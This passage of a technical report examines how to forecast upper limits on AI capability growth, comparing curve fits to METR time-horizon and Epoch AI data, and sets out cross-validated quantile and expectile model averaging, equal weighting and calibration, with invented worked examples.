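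Each curve had at least four or five data points at the earliest cutoffs. At each step, Epoch AI calculated the root mean squared error for the next observation and for all observations within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to use six months as the main horizon, as a compromise between forecasting meaningfully far ahead and working with a short history.

The choice of data points could also affect the result, because more frequent model releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore repeated the exercise with four versions of each data set: only models that beat all earlier ones, only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, and a daily series interpolated between records. The broad conclusions held in all four.

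On the three measures that showed acceleration, the reasoning split did best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single line did best, but the data cover only about a year before the reasoning era, so a change would be hard to detect.

The winning curve's lead was not decisive. Epoch AI reran the comparison after dropping single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and counted a curve as one of the best if it beat the winner in at least 5 percent of these trials. Several other faster-than-linear curves did well on each of the three measures, so Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate.

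This is good evidence against extending the single line from before the reasoning models, at least in programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence about which accelerating curve to trust. Only three separate six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026, so the many overlapping windows largely test the same stretch of history. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before they existed. Epoch AI fitted all the curves by ordinary least squares, and the formula that best follows the middle of the data may not be the best one for a 0.95 quantile.

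### The dispute over a plateau

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off gradually, as a sigmoid does. METR had rejected the sigmoid as a poor fit because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, compared curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve.

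In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. GPT-2 could manage only tasks that take people seconds, so even a large relative error in its horizon adds almost nothing to the squared error in minutes, and the newest few models determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different loss functions make the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

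Their second model is more interesting, because it gives a reason to expect a plateau. It splits the horizon h into two parts:

h = γ₁ · base(d) · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning(d)),

where d is the release date, base and reasoning are both sigmoids, and the reasoning part is zero for models without it. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capabilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

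Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first. Growth slows a little as each sigmoid saturates and stops after the last one does. On this view, the exponential trend has depended on new breakthroughs. They say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another breakthrough as big as reasoning is coming, and they offer the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth.

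A third position is that the data cannot decide. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves for ability over time: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating. It estimates them together with the difficulty of each task, in a Bayesian model. All four predict left-out observations about equally well. Their forecasts for the 50% time horizon are much less alike:

| Curve for ability | Horizon reaches one month (average date and 95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (average date and 95% interval) |
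|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. Each interval assumes that its own curve is right, so a planner who reads only one row underestimates the uncertainty. The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

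This seems to contradict Epoch AI, which found strong evidence of acceleration in the same METR measure. However, the main Bayesian fit uses METR's newer data, which begin at about the time the trend changed and so include little of the slower period. Adding the older models produces a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well, and the analysis did not include a piecewise line. It also tested the fit on observations held out from within the period it covered, whereas Epoch AI tested forecasts. Both results can be right, because progress sped up around 2024 and the data since then do not show whether it is still speeding up.

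### What later models showed

New measurements have already ruled out the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid that starts from zero reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, lists METR's horizons from around the inflection point as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling must have been around three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling, at about five hours, in a measurement METR published seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. The simple sigmoid had the smallest error on past data of all the curves they compared, but it made the worst forecast.

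Later models had much longer time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months. The plateau that the two-part model predicted from July had not appeared by then, though a few months is a short test.

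The original exponential forecast was also too low. Cotra, who works at METR, calculates that the pace from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The more recent pace was more accurate. Under the linear curve, the Bayesian analysis estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1). Starting from five hours in November 2025, this gives 35 hours a year later, with a range of 26 to 47. A 40-hour working week is well inside that range.

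Faster-than-exponential curves have failed too. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, showed models completing four-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of that year. A METR researcher, commenting on the Bayesian analysis, gave a measured figure of 42 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5.

Cotra's forecasts are a small test of upper limits. In January she gave a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and an 80th percentile of about 40. In March a single new model, Opus 4.6, led her to raise her central forecast by a factor of four, to more than 100 hours. By November the frontier was roughly at her January 80th percentile, so the March forecast now looks high unless there is a large jump in December.

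Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra had been released by 20 November 2026, so the frontier rose by at least 12 points a year. That is close to the 14 points a year reported for the reasoning era and does not support a plateau.

These checks have limited power because long horizons are hard to measure. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that range covers nearly 16 months of progress, and almost any of the curves passes through it. The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than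 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An upper limit stated in hours depends on both the doubling time and these estimates.

The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute the exponential growth in hours, but the same progress would follow a different curve if measured by difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues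 that no available measure has units that stand for equal improvements, so whether progress is "exponential" depends on the scale. A planner can handle this by choosing the scale on which the threat is defined and using it throughout.

Evidence from one measure may not carry over to another. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times the one Google measured. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.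 A limit for automated hacking might reasonably be based on METR's trend, but a limit for independent research needs separate data.

### Choosing the set of curves

Averaging the curves spares the forecaster from choosing one, but the result still depends on which curves are included. In the invented example, an equal average of the sigmoid and the exponential gives a forecast of 192.9 in two years. Replacing the sigmoid with the hyperbola raises it to 212.1. Keeping the original pair but shifting the weights from 50:50 to 70:30 in favour of the exponential adds only 6.1 points, about a third as much.

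Extreme weights can matter just as much, because putting all the weight on one curve drops the other. Validation can rule out a curve that has clearly failed, such as the three-and-a-half-hour sigmoid, but it gives little basis for choosing between curves that fit past data equally well. In the example, it can't choose between the exponential and the hyperbola, which differ by half a point after one year and 8 points after two.

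If the weights are positive and add up to one, the average never rises above the highest curve, so a set of only slow curves gives a low limit whatever the weights are. Fitting each curve at the 0.95 level raises it to the upper edge of past data but does not correct its shape. For a planner who treats underprediction as nineteen times as bad as overprediction, leaving out a fast curve is usually a more dangerous mistake than including one that is too fast.

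Adding every fast-growing curve doesn't solve the problem. A hyperbolic curve goes to infinity as it approaches a particular date, and if it has any positive weight, the average does too. METR's data barely constrain that date, so the forecaster would be setting the upper limit by assumption. Leaving the hyperbola out is also an assumption, but it allows a finite limit.

The three studies suggest how easily a forecaster can leave a curve out of the candidate set. Epoch AI's eight curves include no sigmoid, the Bayesian analysis has no piecewise line, and Ge and colleagues did not test the reasoning split. Even all their curves combined would leave out a change of pace that has yet to happen. For example, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of compute.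 A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not come yet. A forecaster can add a curve that bends in 2027, but must base the date and the new slope on an argument about compute, because they can't be estimated from data on past models.

The set of candidate curves therefore can't be expected to be complete, and how complete it needs to be depends on how far ahead the planner is looking. The invented curves differ by less than 7 points after one year, so a set that omits one of them may still give a usable limit for next year's model. After three years they differ by almost 150 points, so omitting one could change the limit much more. The forecaster should also fix the set before seeing the limits it produces, because someone who can add and drop curves afterwards can get nearly any limit.

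## Averaging curves with cross-validated weights

After fixing the set of curves and fitting each one at the chosen level, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each curve. The cross-validated method sets these weights using the same asymmetric loss that was used to fit the curves, calculated on observations left out of the fits.

### From means to quantiles and expectiles

The method began with forecasts of a mean. Hansen and Racine (2012), in *Jackknife model averaging*, left out one observation at a time, fitted every model to the rest and predicted the missing outcome. ("Jackknife" is the statistician's name for leaving out one observation at a time.) If S_ml is the average product of the held-out errors of models m and l, the held-out squared error of an average with weights w is

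CV(w) = Σ_m Σ_l w_m · w_l · S_ml.

The products show how an average can be more accurate than its best member. When two models tend to err in opposite directions, S_ml is negative and their errors partly cancel. Choosing a single model involves comparing only the terms S_mm.

Hansen and Racine discovered after submitting their paper that Wolpert (1992) and Breiman (1996) had already proposed choosing weights by cross-validation, but had supported the idea with simulations and no theory. Hansen and Racine added a proof that the weights become as good as the best possible ones as data accumulate.

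Another test of the method used the hourly earnings of 526 people from a 1976 US survey, fitting thirty models to part of the sample and predicting the rest. When the models were fitted to 100 people, picking a single model gave a median squared error 7 to 34 percent larger than averaging, depending on the selection rule. With 500 people, the gap was at most 1 percent. When a different set of eleven models was fitted to 100 people, picking one by cross-validation did slightly better than averaging. None of these comparisons included an equal-weighted average.

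In *Jackknife model averaging for quantile regressions*, Lu and Su (2015) replaced the squared error with the pinball loss and proved a similar result for quantiles. In their 2014 working paper of the same name, they reported that the gains over other methods were largest at extreme quantiles, which is encouraging for estimating a 95 percent limit. In *Jackknife model averaging for expectile regressions in increasing dimension*, Tu and Wang (2020) did the same for expectiles, again leaving out one observation at a time. In *Optimal model averaging estimator for expectile regressions*, Bai, Zhang and Jiang (2022) left out groups of observations instead, and showed that the average also converges to the truth if one of the candidates is the true model.

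Gu and colleagues then covered quantiles and expectiles with a single theory. They also leave out groups, because the formula that gives every leave-one-out prediction from a single fit with squared errors has no counterpart for the asymmetric losses. In their simulations with 400 observations, leaving out one observation at a time was about as accurate as using five groups, but took about 65 times as long for quantiles and 10 times as long for expectiles. Either method is fast enough for a list of a few dozen AI models.

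### The procedure

Suppose there are n past observations and M candidate curves.

1. Choose the level τ and the loss, and divide the observations at random into J groups of about equal size. Gu and colleagues tried five and ten groups and got almost identical results.
2. Leave out one group and fit all M curves to the remaining observations, using the asymmetric loss. Do this for each group in turn.
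3. With each fit, predict the outcomes in the group it left out. Every observation now has M held-out predictions, one from each curve.
4. Find the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to one, that minimise the total asymmetric loss of the averaged held-out predictions.
5. Fit every curve again to all n observations and average their forecasts with those weights.

With eight curves and five groups, this means 40 fits in step 2 and eight more in step 5.

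Step 4 is a standard optimisation problem. Write ŷ_im for curve m's held-out prediction of outcome i, u_i for the amount by which the average falls short of the outcome, and v_i for the amount by which it overshoots. The forecaster minimises

Σ_i [τ·u_i^p + (1 − τ)·v_i^p]

subject to

Σ_m w_m·ŷ_im + u_i − v_i = y_i, with u_i, v_i, w_m ≥ 0 and Σ_m w_m = 1.

For quantiles (p = 1) this is a linear programme, and for expectiles (p = 2) a quadratic one.

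The held-out predictions in step 4 are essential because weights based on predictions from curves fitted to all the data would favour the curve with the most adjustable constants, which can bend to follow the scatter. Hansen and Racine show that banning negative weights does no harm in ordinary regression when each model contains the one before it. An average with negative weights is then inadmissible, meaning that some other estimator does at least as well whatever the truth is and sometimes does better.

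Using cross-validation to pick a single correct model requires holding out much more of the data. Bousselmi and Ciuperca prove that it identifies the right variables in expectile regression when the validation set has many more observations than the training set. Five-fold cross-validation instead keeps 80 percent of the data for fitting. With 40 frontier models, a split like Bousselmi and Ciuperca's might leave ten for fitting, too few for a four-constant sigmoid at an upper level.

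### How one observation can decide the weights

An invented example with two curves and three held-out outcomes, at τ = 0.9, is small enough to solve by hand.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Curve A predicts | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Curve B predicts | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| Average with a weight of 1/3 on B | 11.3 | 13 | 15 |

If B gets weight w, the averaged predictions are 11 + w, 12 + 3w and 13 + 6w. For models 1 and 2, the average is never below the outcome, so raising w increases the overshoot and adds 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4 to the pinball loss per unit of w. For model 3, the average is too low until w reaches 1/3, and up to that point raising w reduces the loss by 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 per unit. Beyond it, model 3 adds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 per unit. The total loss is therefore lowest at w = 1/3.

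With the expectile loss, the total is

0.1·(1 + w)² + 0.1·(3w)² + 0.9·(2 − 6w)²

as long as w is below 1/3. The derivative is 66.8w − 21.4, so B's weight is about 0.32.

Suppose the outcome of model 3 were 19 instead of 15. Under the pinball loss, each unit increase in w would then reduce the loss by 5.4 and add 0.4 all the way up to w = 1, so B would get all the weight. Under the expectile loss, the derivative would become 66.8w − 64.6, and B would get a weight of about 0.97. If A and B predict 14 and 23 for the next model, changing this one outcome raises the combined limit from about 17 to about 23.

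Models 1 and 2 have almost no influence here. Lowering their outcomes by any amount would leave the pinball weights unchanged, whereas each extra point for model 3 between 13 and 19 adds one sixth to B's weight. Something similar happens with more data, because a linear programme has a solution at a corner of the permitted region. With M curves, the best average therefore gives some curves zero weight, passes exactly through some held-out outcomes, or both, and these zeros and exact matches number at least M − 1. At τ = 0.95, the matched outcomes tend to be near the top of the data, so a few unusually strong models can determine the weights used for every forecast.

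The example also shows that a curve's own record does not determine its weight. Used alone, A has a pinball loss of 1.9 and B only 0.9, yet A gets two thirds of the weight, and the mixture's loss is just 0.23. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Non-nested least-squares model averaging*, work out the reason for squared errors. If an existing average gives up a share η of its weight to a new model, the expected squared error changes by

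−2sη + cη²,

where c measures how far the new model's predictions are from the average, and s measures how far moving towards them corrects the average's errors. A small share helps whenever s is positive, even if the new model is worse than the average on its own. Discarding curves because each predicts poorly alone can therefore remove exactly the one that the others need.

On real data, averaging can be worth using instead of selecting a single model. Cui and Yang's procedure, which adds, removes and replaces candidates while reoptimising the weights, had a lower average test error than all six selection methods on 26 of 32 regression data sets. Those data sets had many explanatory variables to choose from, whereas a forecaster of AI progress has one main variable, time or compute, and chooses between curve shapes.

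### What the optimality theorem promises

For a new outcome y_new, let μ_new be its true quantile or expectile and ŷ_new(w) the averaged forecast. Gu and colleagues define the excess loss of a set of weights as

excess(w) = E[ρ(y_new − ŷ_new(w))] − E[ρ(y_new − μ_new)],

where ρ is the asymmetric loss and the expectation is over the new observation. The subtracted term is the loss that even a forecaster who knew the truth could not avoid. Their theorem is that the cross-validated weights ŵ satisfy

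excess(ŵ) / min_w excess(w) → 1 in probability as n → ∞.

With enough data, the cross-validated average has nearly the same excess loss as the best possible average of those curves, which nobody can identify in advance.

Earlier proofs for quantiles and expectiles used total loss, which is a weaker test than excess loss, the amount above the unavoidable loss. Suppose the unavoidable loss is 1, the best weights add 0.01 and some poor weights add 0.03. The total losses, 1.01 and 1.03, differ by about 2 percent, but the poor weights have three times the excess loss.

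The theorem compares averages of the given curves only. As Hansen and Racine warn about their own version, an estimator outside the set may still be better. Nor does a low pinball loss guarantee that 95 percent of outcomes fall below the averaged limit. The premises are also demanding:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the new outcome is a further draw from the same distribution. A changing trend breaks this premise.
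- The true quantile or expectile is a weighted sum of explanatory variables, possibly infinitely many. The spread of the errors may vary with those variables.
- The true quantile or expectile, the errors and the explanatory variables all have finite 16th moments, so the average of their 16th powers is finite. A Student t distribution meets this condition only if it has more than 16 degrees of freedom, and heavy-tailed data fail it.
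- Every candidate is linear in its unknown constants. As data accumulate, its estimates settle down to fixed values, at the same rate with or without the left-out group.
- Every candidate is wrong, and so is every average of them. The error of the best average may shrink as data accumulate, but not too fast.
- The number of candidates and their size grow slowly. If size and error stay fixed, the number of candidates must grow more slowly than about n^(3/5). If instead the number of candidates is fixed, the number of constants in the largest one must grow more slowly than √n for quantiles and n^(1/4) for expectiles.

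These growth limits describe only what happens as n becomes very large, so they don't help decide whether eight curves are too many for 40 observations.

The linearity requirement alone excludes about half of the curves in time described earlier, namely the sigmoid, the hyperbola, and the exponential with an unknown growth rate. A straight line and a quadratic are linear in their constants, as is a piecewise line if the forecaster knows the date of the bend. One remedy is to fix the nonlinear constants in advance. A sigmoid with a preset steepness and inflection date has only two constants left to estimate, and both enter linearly. The forecaster could include several such sigmoids with different dates, though this would lengthen the list of candidates.

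Gu and colleagues show that if at least one candidate is correct, meaning that it includes every variable that matters, the total weight on correct candidates tends to one. They keep the premises about draws, moments and size, and further assume that no average of wrong candidates alone comes arbitrarily close to the truth. For quantiles, outcomes must also be neither too sparse nor too concentrated near the true value, and the wrong candidates must stay within a fixed distance of it. The averaged constants converge too if the explanatory variables do not nearly duplicate one another and the correct candidates' estimates converge at the usual rate.

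Hansen and Racine's theorem allows only weights that are multiples of 1/N and requires the errors to have 4(N + 1) finite moments, so a grid of tenths requires 44. They regard the grid as an artefact of the proof and ignore it in practice. That is reasonable, since a method may work under weaker conditions than anyone has proved.

*Unified optimal model averaging with a general loss function based on cross-validation* (Yu, Zhang and Liang, 2024) relaxes several of these premises. It allows dependent observations from different distributions, and nonlinear candidates. The pinball loss is one of its examples. Instead of 16 finite moments, it assumes that each candidate's predictions converge to a fixed limit and that small changes in the forecast do not change the loss too sharply.

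This theory could include a sigmoid in principle, but a sigmoid's estimated ceiling is so unstable before growth slows that its predictions may be far from having converged at realistic sample sizes. Yu and colleagues also still assume that the future resembles the past, in the sense that, for any fixed weights, the average loss on the outcomes to be forecast is close to the average loss on those already observed.

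Two other extensions help less. *High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation* (Wan, Fang and Jiang, 2025) allows more candidate models than observations, but requires thin-tailed data and a smooth loss, which rules out the pinball loss. *Optimal Conditional Quantile Prediction via Model Averaging of Partially Linear Additive Models* (Lv and Ma, 2026) and *Jackknife model averaging for additive expectile prediction* (Sun and Zhang, 2024) average models that estimate the shape of each variable's effect from the data. A shape estimated from past AI models gives little guidance about the curve after the most recent one.

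### Simulations and shipping data

Gu and colleagues simulated both situations. To check how fast the weights find a correct model, they generated outcomes from a constant and three variables with normal errors, and added a fourth variable with no effect. The 16 candidates used every combination of the four variables, so only two of them were correct. Equal weighting would give those two 12.5 percent of the weight. These are the average shares that cross-validation with five groups gave them over 500 simulated data sets:

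| Loss and level | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 | n = 800 | n = 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Quantile, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Expectile, 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Expectile, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The 0.05 level is in the lower tail, but the simulated distributions are symmetric, so 0.95 would give the same results. With 100 observations, a third of the weight for the tail quantile still went to wrong models. The conditions were ideal, with independent data, normal errors and the true model among the candidates.

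Expectiles did better at every sample size, but the comparison overstates their advantage because the 0.05 expectile is less extreme than the 0.05 quantile and easier to estimate.

In the other simulations, every candidate was wrong. The main simulation generated outcomes from 1,000 variables with steadily shrinking effects, while the candidates used only the first variable, the first two, and so on, up to 10 candidates for 50 observations and 16 for 400. Cross-validated weights generally beat weights based on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two common scores that reward fit and penalise extra constants. Equal weights did better than cross-validated weights in very small samples, particularly for the median, and Gu and colleagues conclude that they can be the better choice there. In larger samples, equal weights fell well behind when the variables explained much of the outcome.

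Their real data set covers 175 outlets of a shipping carrier, with the logarithm of each outlet's monthly collection volume as the outcome and 14 possible predictors. They ranked the predictors in two ways, by correlation with the volume and by p-value in a regression. For each ranking they built 15 candidate models, starting with a constant and adding one predictor at a time. They then fitted everything to 50, 100 or 150 randomly chosen outlets and predicted the rest, repeating this 500 times. The table gives the loss at level 0.05 as a share of the largest candidate's loss.

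| Loss | Outlets in the fit | Cross-validated (correlation) | Equal (correlation) | Cross-validated (p-value) | Equal (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 50 | 0.340 | 0.509 | 0.152 | 0.196 |
| Pinball | 100 | 0.302 | 0.376 | 0.201 | 0.238 |
| Pinball | 150 | 0.392 | 0.319 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| Expectile | 50 | 0.144 | 0.350 | 0.106 | 0.351 |
| Expectile | 100 | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.074 | 0.130 |
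| Expectile | 150 | 0.070 | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.055 |

Cross-validated weights did better in nine of these twelve comparisons. At level 0.5, they beat equal weights in ten of twelve and nearly tied in one of the other two. The huge improvements over the largest candidate mean little, because a model with 15 constants fitted to 50 outlets is bound to predict tails badly, and even equal weights cut its loss by half or more in nearly every row.

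All three defeats in the table occurred in the largest sample, 150 outlets. This is the reverse of the simulations, where equal weights did best in small samples. Perhaps a few outlets with very low volumes dominate the loss at this level, but the reversal is hard to interpret because the results don't include standard errors.

This is moderate evidence for using cross-validated weights in AI forecasting, but the two problems differ in important ways. The outlets form a cross-section, and random splitting tests predictions for outlets much like those in the fit. The tables also cover only the middle and the lower tail. Real volumes need not be symmetric, so the lower-tail results don't test an upper limit.

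### Why equal weights are hard to beat

For decades, economists have seen simple averages outperform combinations with estimated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the puzzle's name to Stock and Watson (2004), who repeatedly found that simple combinations outperformed sophisticated ones. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the best schemes in Stock and Watson's comparison often made little or no use of past performance. The same survey cites Smith and Wallis (2009), who attribute the puzzle to the error added by estimating the weights, which outweighs the gain if the best weights are close to equal.

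A little algebra shows when this happens. Suppose a forecaster averages two curves and measures squared error. If w* is the best weight on one of them and D is the mean squared difference between their forecasts, using some other weight w adds

D·(w − w*)²

to the expected loss. Equal weights therefore add D·(0.5 − w*)², and an estimated weight adds D times its own mean squared error. D appears in both, so equal weights win whenever the typical error in the estimated weight is larger than the distance from w* to one half. If the best weight is 0.65, for example, an estimate that is typically off by 0.2 does worse than not estimating at all.

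For growth curves, the typical error in the weight can be very large. In the earlier invented frontier, the sigmoid and the exponential nearly coincided in the past, while individual models scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. If there are 40 models and the two curves differ by 1 point at a typical one, the standard error of the weight is about 5/√40, or 0.8, although the weight must lie between 0 and 1. Even if the best weight were exactly one half, the estimate would land on 0 or 1 more than half the time. The two curves are 30 points apart two years ahead, so noise alone could move the combined forecast by that much. At the 0.95 quantile, the standard error would be about twice as large, assuming normal scatter.

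*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, adds that even the best weights often improve little on equal ones. It cites Elliott (2011), who put bounds on the possible gain and found it often too small to make up for the error in estimating the weights. There is no gain at all if all the forecasts have equally variable errors and every pair of errors is equally correlated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) has a comparable result for combining whole probability distributions. Equal weights are optimal if all the forecasts perform equally well on average and one further condition holds, and the paper describes equal performance as a plausible default when the forecaster is unsure. The Bayesian analysis of METR's time horizons, in which four curves predicted left-out observations about equally well, looks like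 such a case.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists two more causes that are familiar from AI data. Hendry and Clements (2004) showed that weights meant to be optimal may do worse than a simple average when every model is wrong and the data contain sudden breaks. Huang and Lee (2010) pointed out that the best weights are closer to equal anyway when the forecasts have little predictive power.

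A statistical test will seldom settle which weights to use. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that when two combinations use the same models with different weights, uncertainty in the models can easily obscure even large differences due to the weights. A forecaster who finds no significant advantage for cross-validation has therefore learned very little about which weights are better.

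Most of this literature concerns forecasts of a mean, and the shipping data show that estimated weights can beat equal weights in a tail. But weights are very hard to estimate well from a few dozen frontier models when several of the curves nearly coincide over the past data, so equal weights are the better starting point there. With equal weights, the forecast depends heavily on which curves are included. For example, three fast curves and one slow one give fast growth 75 percent of the weight. The forecaster can avoid this by first dividing the weight equally among types of growth, such as slowing, steady and accelerating, and then equally among the curves of each type.

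An intermediate option, from Gu and Zou's *Aggregated Expectile Regression by Exponential Weighting*, is to give each expectile curve a weight proportional to exp(−λ × its total held-out loss). Setting λ to zero gives equal weights, and a very large λ puts nearly all the weight on the curve with the lowest loss. The curves can be of any kind, including sigmoids, but the proof requires bounded predictions and fairly thin-tailed errors. The guarantee is also weaker than the theorem for cross-validated weights, because it compares the average with the best single curve rather than the best mixture.

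In the worked example, Gu and Zou's default of λ = 1 gives B a weight of about 0.69, compared with 0.32 from cross-validation. Their method bases the weights on each curve's own loss and ignores how well the curves complement each other. The result also depends on the units. Recording the same outcomes in tenths of a point would make every squared error 100 times as large and give B nearly all the weight, so the forecaster has to choose a scale before choosing λ.

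A quick check on any data-based weights is to drop each frontier model in turn and recalculate them. In the worked example, dropping model 3 reduces the cross-validated weight on B from 1/3 to zero.

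## How averaging changes calibration and how calibration is tested

Cross-validation chooses weights that give a low average loss, and the optimality theorem of Gu and colleagues guarantees nothing more. A planner also needs correct coverage, and a forecast can have one without the other.

### Low loss and correct coverage

Suppose half of next year's models are frontier models, with an average score of 174 on the invented index from earlier, and the other half are small models, with an average of 144. Scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The table compares three ways of setting a 0.95 limit.

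| Method | Limit for small models | Limit for frontier models | Coverage | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 0.95 quantile of each group | 152.2 | 182.2 | 95% | 0.52 |
| Group average plus 5 points | 149.0 | 179.0 | 84% | 0.67 |
| One limit for all models | 180.4 | 180.4 | 95% | 1.19 |

Adding 5 points to each group's average gives a much lower loss than using one limit for all, but outcomes exceed those limits at about three times the nominal rate. The single limit has the right overall coverage only because too many frontier models exceed it (about 10 percent) and too few small models do (almost none). The overall figure would therefore mislead a planner who worries about the frontier.

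*Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) uses "average calibration" to mean correct coverage across a whole data set, and notes that forecasts that ignore every input can have it and still be nearly useless. The paper also proves that for any quantile forecasts with perfect average calibration on a finite data set, other forecasts exist with lower pinball loss at every level but worse calibration. This is mainly a danger with very flexible models such as neural networks, which can follow individual data points more closely than a growth curve with three constants can.

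Even with a simple curve, a limit can have poor coverage and still have a pinball loss close to the minimum. Close to the true quantile, the coverage error grows in proportion to the error in the limit, but the excess loss grows with the square of that error. For a normal distribution, the expected pinball loss of a limit with 90 percent coverage is only 8 percent higher than that of the correct 0.95 limit, although outcomes exceed it twice as often.

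Averaging also removes a safeguard on coverage. Quantile regression gives a curve with a free constant term roughly the right coverage on the data used for fitting, because otherwise shifting the whole curve up or down would reduce the loss. The average has no free constant of its own, and the weights cannot raise it above the highest curve.

The forecaster can restore the missing shift by adding a constant to the averaged limit, as *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) does to correct systematic bias. If the constant minimises the pinball loss on held-out outcomes, about 95 percent of those outcomes will lie at or below the shifted limit. Conformal adjustment works much like this, setting a margin from past errors. Both methods depend on future errors resembling past ones.

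Loss and calibration also come apart on real data. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared three forecasts of the 0.01 quantile of daily returns on S&P futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. They split the average pinball loss into three parts:

loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is how much the loss would fall if the forecaster corrected the forecasts by regressing outcomes on them. Discrimination is how much lower the corrected forecasts' loss is than a constant forecast's. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's loss, which was 5.579 here.

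| Forecast | Loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value of calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (uses price movements within each day) | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| GARCH (a standard volatility model) | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Quantile of the past 250 trading days | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

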